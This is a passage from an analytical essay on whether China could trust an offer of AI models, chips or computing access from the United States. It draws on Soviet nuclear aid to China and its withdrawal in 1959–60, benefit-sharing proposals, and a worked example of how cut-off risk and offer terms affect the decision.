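A sceptic might doubt that these purchases show much about how China would respond to an offer from a rival. China bought Western factories as its relations with the West were improving, and West Germany was no threat to it when Volkswagen arrived. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and had lost many of its other arms customers. None of these sellers resembled the Soviet Union of 1959, which was powerful and increasingly at odds with Beijing.

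The reply is a good answer to the examples of the 1973 purchases and Volkswagen, and it also explains most of the Russian sales of the 1990s. The later Russian sales are harder to explain by Russian weakness, because by 2008 the Russian economy had recovered and China was less important to its arms makers. But relations were good, so even these sales show only that China would deal again with a country that had once abandoned it.

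The reply is much weaker against the example of China's trade with the United States after 1989. Washington had imposed sanctions and was strong enough to impose more. In 1990 the government researcher He Xin warned that the Americans would try to hold China down as it grew, and urged the leadership to build economic defences. Gewirtz writes that many Chinese thought him reactionary or paranoid. Although he had access to the premier, Li Peng, China kept deepening its ties with the American economy.

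China even bought American nuclear technology. It chose the AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse, and had a Russian company supply the enriched uranium for the first four. In January 2011 it signed a $35 million contract with Westinghouse for equipment to make the fuel in China, and the production line opened in 2015. The United States was still refusing to sell China weapons. China evidently thought it could manage the risk by using a second supplier and learning to make the fuel.

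The telecommunications company ZTE had managed the risk far less well. In 2018, five years after Xi began warning about foreign control of key technologies, it still relied on the United States for about a quarter of the components in its equipment. This is strong evidence that Chinese companies would depend on a rival country's products when they were good enough, but weaker evidence that the state would, because a company has less reason than a government to plan for a war or a diplomatic crisis.

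The American ban on sales to ZTE that year changed minds in China, although President Trump later lifted it. Li Qingsi, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said the case had disillusioned people who wanted to rely on the United States for development, and called for a return to "the tradition of self-reliance". Gewirtz found that many former officials and prominent thinkers who had accepted dependence on the United States now considered it too dangerous. Others still disagreed. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, called separating the two economies "dangerous" and wanted China to treat American companies as allies, because they had their own reasons to keep selling.

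## The view that access can be offered on terms China could trust

Yao Yang expected American companies to keep selling because it was in their interest. Several researchers on AI agreements have considered a harder case, where the supplier's interests change once the buyer depends on it. They think Washington could still offer a rival access to AI on acceptable terms, usually through some form of benefit-sharing.

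### Why offer a rival anything

A trained model is a set of files, so Washington could give Beijing a copy of its best one and still have its own. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the giver would lose only its lead, and that the lead is itself dangerous. If one country is about to gain unassailable military power through AI, the other has a reason to attack first, which neither would have if both had equally good AI.

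In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about safety. They argue that countries racing to be first may take more risks than they otherwise would. A country sure of a share of the gains loses less by coming second, so it can be more careful.

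Both arguments apply better to China than to a country with no advanced AI programme to slow down. They also suggest that the supplier would have a reason to keep its word, because China would probably start racing again if it lost its share. Khrushchev had less to fear in 1959, because withholding the teaching model lost him Chinese goodwill but didn't bring a Chinese bomb any closer.

China's purchases of Russian centrifuges and American reactors give this view some support. The terms of those sales seem to have mattered more to Beijing than the seller's past reliability.

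But sharing can also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technology from the leader brings the other side close enough to think it can win. A government that expects to be rewarded for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, so it has more to bargain with. Most proposals therefore require something in return.

### What the proposals offer and ask

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an early version of the idea, a "Frontier AI Collaborative". This international body would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them, mainly to help countries that the AI industry serves badly. More speculatively, the paper suggests that legitimate access to powerful AI might also reduce instability among competing states.

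*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance modelled loosely on President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI and help keep dangerous systems away from non-members. In return, they could choose among subsidised use of models, computing power to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

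O'Keefe envisions the United States and its democratic allies as the core of the alliance, and poorer countries as the main recipients. He leaves open whether China could join, but concedes that if China builds its own chip industry, the scheme "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". By then China would also need the alliance's chips less, so it would have less reason to join.

Dennis and colleagues also write mostly about poorer countries, but they suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might consider "restricted and conditional" sharing with competitors, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They warn that this would be politically harder and riskier for security than sharing with other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise describes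 shared AI resources mainly as a way to attract states not at the forefront.

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because Beijing might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep a powerful technology to itself. Washington might also have to share power, by giving China the weights of its best models or a veto over their development and use. Justen also suggests a smaller trade, in which a competitor would receive specialised AI for defence in return for promising to stop certain high-risk projects and not to steal American model weights.

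Goldstein and Salib go furthest in treating China as an equal. They want the two governments to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and channel their AI investment into it. The joint laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models because either side could secretly build a better one and share the inferior version. Their plan only partly solves this problem, since China would still have to believe that no secret American laboratory was ahead of the joint one.

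Other plans would limit American AI development too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war over a large American lead. To avoid war, Washington lets China verify that American development is moving slowly, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that both countries stop advancing towards AI far beyond human ability. China would be one of the first two members of the council governing the agreement.

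The journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposes a more direct trade. According to the summary in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, he would have the United States end its chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states. He argues that the controls cannot stop China from building powerful AI, and that Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

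Justen suggests offering China models one to three generations behind the best. If Mallaby is right about the gap, China might already have models as good, and the offer would be a poor inducement. Computing power would probably be worth more to China. But rented computing is among the easiest kinds of access to cut off, so the offer China would value most could also be the riskiest for it to rely on.

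### What Washington has offered

The United States has not publicly offered China AI models or computing power in return for commitments on AI safety. At the first official AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Carnegie argues that the United States should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments in 2026, as it did in 2024. The Chinese position in Geneva suggests that Beijing wanted to buy American chips, but it does not show that Beijing would accept conditions for buying them.

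American policy had moved towards denial by the end of President Biden's term. A rule published in January 2025 divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China was in the group barred from receiving these exports. The Trump administration said it would replace the rule. Dennis and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also excluding China from their services in January 2025.

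The closest thing to an offer came in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200 chip. FDD (2025), a think tank that criticised the decision, calls the H200 nearly six times as powerful as the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The American government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. A cash sale would avoid the kind of debt Mao worried about in 1960, but it would not guarantee the buyer any later chips.

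Trump and Xi agreed on government talks about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander advised both sides not to negotiate over export controls or access to American models in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They wanted a modest exchange of technical practice on risks such as cyberattacks. Asia Times (2026) reported that many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground, and that they expected tighter controls.

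At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that the governments would also create a channel for serious incidents. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses the term AI. "Benefits" could in principle include sharing models, but both governments promised only to exchange views.

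On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list access to models or chips among the aims. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. An arrangement this limited does not test whether China would accept AI access from a rival.

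### What remains after a withdrawal

A country considering an offer can ask what it would keep if the supplier withdrew. That depends much more on the form of access than on how generous the offer is.

| Form of access | What China would keep | What the supplier could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's servers | Saved answers and experience of using it | The whole service |
| Rented computing | Data and weights already copied elsewhere | The machines |
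| Bought chips | The chips, until they fail or become outdated | Spare parts, updates and newer chips |
| Copied weights | The model | Later models |
| Trained people | Their knowledge and skills | Further training and news of later research |
| Joint facility | Equipment in China and results already copied there | Equipment abroad, and the partner's staff and money |

Training is the hardest kind of help to take back. Moscow could recall the specialists who lectured in Beijing, but the Chinese they had taught stayed, as did the research reactor. A country may still pay to train people whom foreign companies then hire away. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there.

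The location of a joint facility matters a great deal. China was entitled to the results of the nuclear research institute at Dubna, but the accelerator was in the Soviet Union, outside Moscow. Goldstein and Salib do not say where their proposed joint laboratory would have its computers. If the training computers were in the United States, China could lose access to them overnight, though it would still have any copy of the latest model it had already received. It could keep running that model on its half of the shared computing power only if those machines were in China.

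Suppliers often regard the power to withdraw access as an advantage. Dennis and colleagues list it among the attractions of cloud computing, because a provider can adjust access as needs change. They also discuss chips with built-in controls on how a buyer uses them. Such controls might persuade Washington to sell chips it would otherwise withhold. But they could also give the seller power over a machine in China that the buyer had paid for, making the purchase more like a rental.

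### How well the safeguards would work

The simplest safeguard is for the supplier to deliver the most important item first. If the teaching model had reached China in the autumn of 1958, the Soviet Union could not have withheld it in its letter of June 1959. In an AI deal, the supplier could likewise deliver chips or weights before China made any large sacrifice.

Justen suggests a gentler version in which both sides take small, reversible steps. China might halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if Washington broke the agreement. This would work best in the first months, because China would gradually lose the ability to restart as its researchers found other jobs and its chips became outdated.

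Buying from several suppliers protected China's nuclear power programme in the 1990s, because France, Canada and Russia were unlikely to withdraw together. It would offer less protection for advanced chips. O'Keefe writes that the United States and its democratic partners contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and that one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. *Chips for Peace* also proposes that its members coordinate their export controls, so China could lose access to all of them at once, even if it had separate contracts with several.

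Escrow means giving something valuable to a third party, which releases it if one side breaks the agreement. Justen describes this as a speculative idea, in which the side at fault might forfeit a large sum to the other. Money would be poor compensation if nobody would sell China replacement chips. Spare chips or a copy of the model weights, held by a neutral country, would be more useful. That country would have to be able to resist American pressure, and someone would have to decide who was at fault. An arbiter might have struggled to decide whether the June 1959 letter broke the whole 1957 accord or only postponed part of it.

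Mutual dependence can discourage a cut-off without an arbiter. China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, in response to American tariffs in 2025. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China therefore has something to withhold if Washington cuts off AI access, whereas in 1960 it had little that Moscow needed. But the two countries already depended on each other when they imposed the tariffs and the export controls. Mutual dependence gives both sides more to lose from a cut-off but does not rule one out, and in a war over Taiwan both might care little about those losses.

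A treaty would state what each side owed and could require a period of notice. Justen also proposes agreeing on penalties in advance and having an international body check compliance. The 1957 accord was a signed agreement between allies, but no court could make Moscow honour it. An American treaty would be public, so breaking it would damage Washington's reputation more than withholding a secret sample bomb damaged Moscow's at first. Justen also wants the United States to build a record of keeping smaller promises, though the 2018 ban on sales to ZTE is a bad start to such a record in China.

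Justen admits that all these tools might fail if one country came close to a decisive lead. A government that expected AI to make it safe from retaliation would have little reason to fear penalties or a bad reputation. Even if the United States had no such plans, China might refuse a deal because it could not rule them out.

### The difficulty of enforcing an irrevocable gift

The features that would protect China would also make the agreement harder for the supplier to enforce. If the United States gave China the weights of its best model in return for a promise not to train a more powerful one, it could not take the weights back after China broke the promise. If the model stayed on American servers, the United States could end the service the same day, but China would know this when deciding whether to accept. O'Keefe argues that shared benefits have to strengthen the countries that receive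 them, but that a country should not be able to break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets".

Delivering access in instalments would partly solve the problem. The supplier could hand over one generation of chips or weights each year, as long as China kept its promises. If China broke them, it would keep what it had already received, but Washington could withhold the next delivery. This leverage would be limited, because China would give up no more to keep the deliveries coming than they were worth to it. If the arrangement had a known last delivery, Washington would have no such leverage after it.

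Soviet aid was structured somewhat like this, since China received and kept the missiles and the reactor before the teaching model was due. But Moscow left the most valuable item until late. If the instalments had been of similar value, China would have had less reason to feel cheated when one failed to arrive.

Washington could also give access permanently and use tariffs or sanctions to punish China for breaking its promises. But China would still be exposed to American pressure outside AI, and years of sanctions and tariffs have given it practice in resisting that.

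How much enforcement a deal needs depends on its purpose. If Washington offers access in exchange for restraint, it needs some way to respond if China abandons that restraint. If it mainly wants to reassure China that the United States would not use any lead in AI to dominate it, a permanent transfer works better than a revocable one, because China would not have to trust the United States to keep providing access.

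The United States may be able to reassure China without offering it access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make credible promises about its use of powerful AI, for example by training its models to follow rules that include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Training does not always make models follow such rules, and China would need some way to check that they do. This approach would not make China dependent on a supplier, but it would give China no computing power.

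### A worked example

An invented example shows how the chance of a cut-off, the terms of the offer and the memory of 1960 interact. A Chinese laboratory wants to train a model. The training requires 600 unit-months of computing, where a unit is a fixed number of chips, so it would take six months on 100 units. An American company offers to rent the laboratory 40 units.

If the laboratory refuses, it builds 80 units of Chinese computing and finishes in 7.5 months. If it accepts, it spends less on Chinese machines and has only 60 units of its own, but renting another 40 gives it 100 and it finishes in 6 months. If the American company cuts it off just as training begins, the laboratory is left with its own 60 units and needs 10 months.

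Accepting therefore saves 1.5 months if the supply lasts and adds 2.5 months if it does not. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the expected time after accepting is 6(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 6 + 4*p* months. Refusing takes 7.5 months, so a laboratory that cares only about the average time should accept if it thinks *p* is below 37.5 per cent.

The loss comes from the 20 Chinese units that the laboratory never built. Some American analysts recommend policies meant to have roughly this effect in other countries. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends supporting access to useful AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computing power that countries control themselves.

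The Soviet withdrawal could change the laboratory's decision by raising its estimate of *p*. Suppose an official remembers four comparable deals, one of which ended in a cut-off. The official puts the chance of a cut-off at 25 per cent, expects training to take 7 months, and accepts the offer. A colleague who adds the Soviet case counts two cut-offs in five deals, or 40 per cent, expects training to take 7.6 months, and so refuses.

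The colleague may be giving the old case too much weight. The Soviet Union was a different kind of supplier, since it was not selling mainly for profit and its leader had a test ban to protect. But an official who left the case out because it was old would be ignoring an example of a supplier whose interests changed within two years. The case matters most when the official's estimate is already close to the threshold. If the official had put the chance at 5 per cent, one more bad case would probably not have changed the decision.

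Better terms can make the offer worth accepting, even to someone who remembers the Soviet withdrawal well. The table shows the results of changing one term at a time.

| Terms of the offer | Months if supply lasts | Months after a cut-off | Accepting saves time on average if the chance of a cut-off is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rented units, no protection | 6 | 10 | below 37.5% |
| Three months' notice | 6 | 8 | below 75% |
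| 20 replacement units held in escrow | 6 | 7.5 | below 100% |
| 40 units bought and delivered first | 6 | 6 | anything |
| 40 rented units, with all 80 Chinese units built anyway | 5 | 7.5 | below 100% |

Three months' notice helps because the laboratory can complete half the work with 100 units and then needs only five more months to finish with 60, provided it can first copy the partly trained model off the rented machines. Building all 80 Chinese units protects the laboratory without any promise from the supplier, but the laboratory has to pay for both sets of machines. This option is closest to what Nie Rongzhen and Zhou Enlai recommended, because the foreign supply adds to China's own effort instead of replacing it.

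Dividing the order between two suppliers helps only a little. If each rents out 20 units and one withdraws, the laboratory has 80 units and finishes in 7.5 months, no later than if it had refused. But either supplier might withdraw. If they decide independently, the threshold for each one's chance of withdrawing rises from 37.5 to about 44 per cent, and if both follow orders from Washington, it doesn't rise at all.

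The example leaves out several drawbacks for China. It treats every month as equally valuable, although a laboratory that finishes just after a rival may lose much more than a few weeks. It covers a single training run, but Chinese chip makers that lose orders may fall behind for years. It also omits whatever China promised in return for the offer and the risk that the American company would inspect the work on its machines.

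The largest omission is what a supplier could gain by threatening a cut-off without carrying it out. Once the laboratory relies on the 40 rented units, losing them would delay it by four months, so it would prefer any concession less harmful than that delay. Suppose it makes a concession as harmful as a three-month delay. The supply continues and training takes 6 months, but the laboratory is as badly off as if training had taken 9, compared with 7.5 if it had refused the offer. The chance of a cut-off in this case is zero, so the laboratory would have accepted the offer under the 37.5 per cent rule.

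Dennis and colleagues describe this danger for poorer countries that come to depend on foreign AI. They also warn that a powerful state could restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then ease the restriction in return for concessions. An American offer to relax chip controls in exchange for safety commitments could look like this tactic to Beijing, even if Washington had imposed the controls for other reasons.

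A buyer cannot judge a supplier only by how often it has cut customers off, because some customers may have quietly given in to threats. But better terms limit what a threat can achieve. With 20 replacement units in escrow, a cut-off would delay the laboratory by only 1.5 months. A single threat could then take away the laboratory's whole gain from accepting access, but could not leave it worse off than if it had refused. The supplier could make another threat during the next training run, so the escrow would have to grow as the laboratory rented more.

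## Did Moscow stop its aid to gain leverage?

If Moscow withheld the teaching model to change Chinese policy, the episode is a good precedent for people who suspect that foreign AI access is a means of control. It is a weaker precedent if Moscow had simply decided that China should not have a bomb, because then no concession would have secured the model. Historians have offered several reasons for the Soviet decision, and the question for each is what China could have done to reverse it.

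### Aid in return for Mao's support

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev gave China nuclear aid in exchange for Mao's backing, which he needed against rivals at home and in disputes with other communist parties. The dates fit this well. He offered the research reactor in October 1954, during the struggle to succeed Stalin. In March 1957, more than six months after China's requests, Moscow agreed to provide five missile teachers and two sample missiles. Shen and Xia attribute that agreement largely to China's help during the crises in Poland and Hungary the previous autumn. That June, Khrushchev expelled his main opponents from the party's Central Committee. On 5 July he sent a senior colleague, Anastas Mikoyan, to China to seek Mao's opinion, and Mao supported him. Seventeen days later Moscow agreed to help with new weapons.

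Shen and Xia cite no document in which Khrushchev describes such a bargain, and write that they "strongly believe" he was repaying Mao. The American political scientist Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, asked why Khrushchev would concede so much in late 1957, when he had already beaten his rivals. He suggested that Khrushchev still needed Mao at that November's conference of communist parties in Moscow, where the Polish leader and others wanted more independence and Mao championed the formula "the socialist camp headed by the Soviet Union".

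If this is right, Mao had leverage over Khrushchev in 1957 because he could withhold support that Khrushchev badly needed. It would also mean that the aid ended partly because Khrushchev no longer needed that support, so China could not have restored the aid by offering more support. But Khrushchev was secure by March 1958, when he became head of government, and in April he was still promising Zhou Enlai that the teaching model would come quickly. His security explains why he felt free to stop the aid, but something else must have made him want to.

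China's support for Soviet disarmament proposals may have been part of the same trade. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* compares two Chinese documents. In December 1957 the government fully supported a Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests for two or three years. In October 1960, after the recall, the foreign ministry told its embassies that while imperialism existed, China could not possibly agree to Khrushchev's plan for complete disarmament. The article concludes that China had given its support in exchange for technical help. However, the two proposals were very different, because a temporary halt in tests would not have restricted China in 1957, when it had no bomb to test, whereas complete disarmament would have ended its programme.

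Arkhipov, the head of the Soviet specialists, remembered China as less cooperative. According to his memoirs, as reported by Shen and Xia, Moscow asked China in 1958 to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons, and China did not reply. When Moscow asked for its views on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, China answered that it expected the Soviet Union to honour its agreements and supply equipment for making the "final products". In this exchange, China rather than the Soviet Union tied arms control to the promised aid.

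### The radio station and the submarine fleet

In September 1963 the Chinese government accused Soviet leaders of making "unreasonable demands" in 1958 to bring China under Soviet military control. It said Moscow had refused to provide the bomb not long after China rejected those demands, which suggests the refusal was a punishment. The demands were probably the proposals for a jointly owned radio station and submarine fleet. After his first talk with Ambassador Yudin about the fleet, Mao told his doctor that the Soviet Union's real purpose was "to control us", according to Pantsov and Pivovarov.

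This was a good moment for Moscow to use its nuclear aid as leverage, because it had not yet delivered the teaching model and it wanted something from China. Khrushchev thought the Soviet submarines in the Baltic and Black Seas were badly placed for a war with the United States. He later recalled hoping to trade a base on the Soviet Arctic coast for one on the Chinese coast, though China would have had little use for an Arctic base.

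But Khrushchev did not threaten to withhold the bomb. When Yudin reported Mao's anger, Soviet leaders were surprised and rather offended. They considered but never approved a message to Mao denying any plan for joint ownership and promising further help with the Chinese navy. Khrushchev then flew to Beijing with an offer of help for 47 industrial enterprises. On 3 August the two defence ministers signed an agreement for the radio station on Chinese terms. The following February, Moscow agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel and two types of missile, along with technical blueprints. As in 1957, it refused to help with nuclear-powered submarines.

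China therefore rejected both proposals without any obvious loss of aid that summer. There are some signs that the Soviet attitude cooled later in the year. Pantsov and Pivovarov write that the number of Soviet specialists in China fell by almost half in 1958, to 1,285, and that on 30 October Khrushchev called for trade with China to be cut "somewhat, not sharply". The number of specialists may have fallen partly because Mao had complained to Yudin about some of them. Khrushchev's remark about trade is harder to explain that way, but by then the two governments had also fallen out over Jinmen.

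Mao could have been right to object to the joint fleet even if Moscow never threatened him, because joint ownership would have given Soviet officers a say in China's defence without Moscow having to withhold anything. That danger is a reason to look closely at who would own and run a shared facility, but it differs from the danger that a supplier will cut off its customer to win a concession.

### Jinmen and the captured missile

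Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen on 23 August 1958. Beijing had not consulted Moscow, but other governments held Moscow partly responsible. Shen and Xia call the attack "the straw that broke the camel's back" and argue that it convinced Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. During the crisis, the Soviet Union twice declared publicly that its nuclear weapons protected China. Shen and Xia interpret this as an attempt to return to the earlier arrangement, in which China had Soviet protection but no bomb.

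Pantsov and Pivovarov give details that make Khrushchev look less alarmed. In mid-July, after an American news agency reported that China was planning an attack, the Soviet foreign ministry suggested that Yudin warn Beijing against it. Khrushchev and Mikoyan decided not to burden Yudin with this. On 16 September, at the height of the crisis, Khrushchev asked the Chinese ambassador to tell Mao to step up the bombardment. He also offered bombers with Soviet crews, under Chinese command. Thirteen days later the two governments signed the supplementary agreement on nuclear projects. Either Khrushchev became alarmed afterwards, when he thought about what could have happened, or he hid his alarm from his ally during the crisis.

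Some Soviet caution also predates the shelling of Jinmen. On 30 June the Soviet leadership approved instructions for talks with a Chinese military delegation, which forbade the defence ministry to show working models of atomic weapons or discuss the military use of radioactive materials. The instructions covered only those talks, and Soviet bomb designers were lecturing in China at the time, so this was not a decision to withhold the teaching model. Still, Moscow's doubts probably began before the shelling.

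A smaller quarrel, over an American missile, looks more like bargaining than anything else in the episode. During the crisis, Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, which were new heat-seeking air-to-air missiles, and one landed without exploding. Soviet advisers reported this to Moscow, which asked to examine the missile. The Chinese at first did not answer, then said they were still studying it. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a Soviet missile with a much longer range than the ones China had. Several months later, China reluctantly handed over the Sidewinder. It was badly reassembled and lacked the heat sensor, which the Soviets particularly wanted. Soviet officials suspected that the Chinese had either lost the sensor or kept it.

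Moscow wanted a Sidewinder missile from China, withheld something China wanted, and eventually got most of the missile. According to Sergei Khrushchev's biography of his father, Khrushchev decided sometime after the Jinmen crisis that China could have a sample R-12 after all, but that he had to reconsider giving it the bomb. If he decided this after the Sidewinder arrived, China had regained the prospect of one R-12 by giving way.

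Shen and Xia think the quarrel also led Khrushchev to break his promise of the teaching model, in retaliation. If so, China might have got the model by handing over the Sidewinder promptly and complete. But they rely on Khrushchev's memoirs, and he had an obvious interest in making the refusal look like China's fault. In another recollection, quoted by Pantsov and Pivovarov, he asked how the Soviets could have supplied a bomb "like obedient slaves" to people who were denouncing them. The first major Chinese attack on Soviet doctrine came in April 1960, ten months after the letter that withheld the bomb, so he seems to have mixed up the events of the two years. The missing sensor probably strengthened a decision he was already inclined to make.

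### The test ban and the fear of a Chinese bomb

The CPSU Central Committee said it was withholding the model because of the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. Soviet behaviour elsewhere suggests that this reason was at least partly sincere, although governments often give respectable reasons for decisions they have made on other grounds.

Clemens describes a change in the Soviet position on whether other countries should join a test ban. In July 1957 a Soviet negotiator said he saw no real reason why China should not join. In December 1958, soon after the Geneva talks began, his successor, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to a Western draft that provided for other countries to join. He warned that the West was letting "a genie from a bottle" that it could not put back. Clemens takes this as a sign of growing Soviet concern about China, although Tsarapkin's quoted words do not name it. A month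 later Moscow accepted that others could join, provided the treaty did not depend on it. On 12 June 1959 Radio Moscow attacked the American claim that nobody could trust a test ban without China. Eight days later the Central Committee withheld the teaching model. If Washington had discovered a Soviet bomb in Beijing that month, the discovery would have strongly supported the American claim.

One conversation fits less well with the view that Khrushchev was anxious to hide military aid to China from the West. On 23 June, three days after the date of the letter, he told Averell Harriman, a visiting American politician and former ambassador to Moscow, that the Soviet Union had shipped rockets to China. But he spoke of rockets and not of nuclear warheads, and he may have wanted to unsettle American planners.

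Moscow did not deliver the model in autumn 1958 as it had promised. Either the test ban or the quarrel with Mao could explain this, and the timing does not show which. The Geneva talks opened on 31 October, a few weeks after the Jinmen crisis and around the time China was expecting the model.

Other accounts give fear as the main motive. Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet arms control diplomat whom Shen and Xia quote, says Khrushchev stopped helping because he feared that Mao's government would pull Moscow into a conflict with the Western powers. The historian Victor Gobarev believes Khrushchev feared China itself. In his account, as Shen and Xia summarise it, Khrushchev was the last romantic believer in world revolution when he promised the technology in 1957, but he gradually realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union.

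Shen and Xia disagree with Gobarev about both decisions. They think Khrushchev acted in 1957 to win political support, while Gobarev thinks he acted out of idealism. They explain the 1958 decision as a reaction to specific Chinese actions, while Gobarev attributes it to a growing fear of attack. They are closer to Timerbaev, since they also think the shelling of Jinmen made Mao seem reckless. But Timerbaev's explanation could hold even if Khrushchev still needed Mao's political support, because he might have refused to risk a nuclear war for it.

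Chinese leaders had said things that might frighten an ally. In early 1955 their ambassador told a Soviet official that China could survive losing "100 million men or more" in an American nuclear attack. In November 1957 Mao told the Moscow conference that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would live under socialism. The Wilson Center's dossier on the defence talks describes Soviet foreign ministry officials carefully collecting such remarks after the recall in 1960, when they may have been looking for a justification. Khrushchev made his promise more than two years after the ambassador's remark, and Mao's speech did not slow the aid, so Timerbaev's explanation depends on Jinmen having made such remarks more believable. Gobarev's explanation is the hardest to support for 1959, when the two countries were still allies and China was years away from having a bomb.

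If Khrushchev acted because of the test ban or either of these fears, China had almost nothing to offer him. It could have promised never to test a weapon, but then it would have had little use for a sample bomb. It could have promised to consult Moscow before its next military action, but Khrushchev could not have enforced that promise once China had the bomb.

### A gift to Eisenhower?

In August 1963, the Chinese government said the refusal had been a "presentation gift" for Khrushchev's talks with President Eisenhower in the United States in September 1959. Clemens finds this "not so plausible", because Moscow and Washington had not yet arranged the visit when Moscow refused in June. He also doubts that Moscow would have told Washington so much about its military dealings with Beijing. The refusal would have been little use as a gift unless Washington knew about it, and the Soviet Central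 Committee's stated worry was that the West might find out about the bomb at all.

A milder version of the charge is much closer to the truth. In the June 1959 letter, Soviet leaders openly put an agreement with Washington and London ahead of a promise to Beijing. They had a summit in mind, even if they had not planned this visit. China was right to feel that Moscow was sacrificing Chinese interests for better relations with the West. But abandoning China to please the West was not an attempt to gain leverage over China.

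### Whether China could have won the aid back

In both the June 1959 letter and the July 1960 note, Moscow announced decisions it had already taken. Neither document set out a demand that China could have accepted in return for the aid. In 1960 some nuclear specialists were already on their way home when the note arrived, so China had no chance to comply before the withdrawal began.

The best evidence that Moscow attached an unspoken condition to its aid comes from Sergei Khrushchev's biography, as Shen and Xia use it. He writes that further nuclear aid was to depend on relations between the two countries. If relations did not improve, the Soviet attitude to China mastering atomic technology would be "the later the better". Shen and Xia similarly argue that Moscow at first meant the 1959 refusal only as a warning. They point to the naval agreement signed that February and to the defence specialists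 Moscow kept sending to China.

Both facts are also consistent with denial. Moscow kept supplying conventional submarines and missiles while holding back the bomb and nuclear-powered submarines, as it would if its main concern was nuclear weapons. A warning also has to make clear what the other side should change. The Central Committee wrote about Geneva and did not mention Jinmen or the Sidewinder, so its message would have been a poor warning to Mao about his conduct.

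The Nuclear Museum, drawing on a book by Reed and Stillman, reports that Khrushchev concluded in May 1959 that the Soviet Union should "under no circumstances" go on transferring atomic secrets to China. If so, the letter's mention of a further decision in two years was little more than politeness. But this report is second-hand, and Moscow continued some nuclear help for another year. Khrushchev may have meant only the design of the bomb.

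By 1962 Moscow's policy was plainly to deny China the bomb. According to a Chinese statement that Clemens quotes, Soviet officials told Beijing in August that they had responded favourably to an American proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to transfer them or the knowledge of how to make them. Other countries would promise not to make or accept them, so China would have had to give up its pursuit of the bomb. China replied that Moscow could make commitments for itself but not for China.

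The recall of 1960 looks more like pressure. Moscow withdrew its specialists from steelworks and universities as well as nuclear plants, during an argument about doctrine, and a test ban cannot explain that. Nie had already guessed that no more help would come until the two parties settled their differences. If Moscow wanted something in return for its aid, it was probably that China stop challenging its leadership of the communist world. But Soviet leaders did not say how much agreement would be enough, or promise to send the specialists back if they got it. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal of the bomb a "blunder", partly because it left Moscow without leverage.

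The evidence suggests that Moscow withheld the teaching model of the bomb in 1959 to keep China from getting the weapon, and recalled its experts in 1960 both to punish China and to put pressure on it. The Sidewinder quarrel is the only clear case of Moscow withholding one thing to get another. A Chinese official who now sees an offer of AI models or chips as a trap, meant to extract concessions later, is therefore reading too much into the Soviet case. Khrushchev seems to have made his promise for his own reasons and broken it when those reasons changed. This may be the worse danger for a country that relies on its supplier, because such a country can sometimes end a threat by giving way, but China could not have obtained the teaching model that way.

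## What the withdrawal cost China and what it gained Moscow

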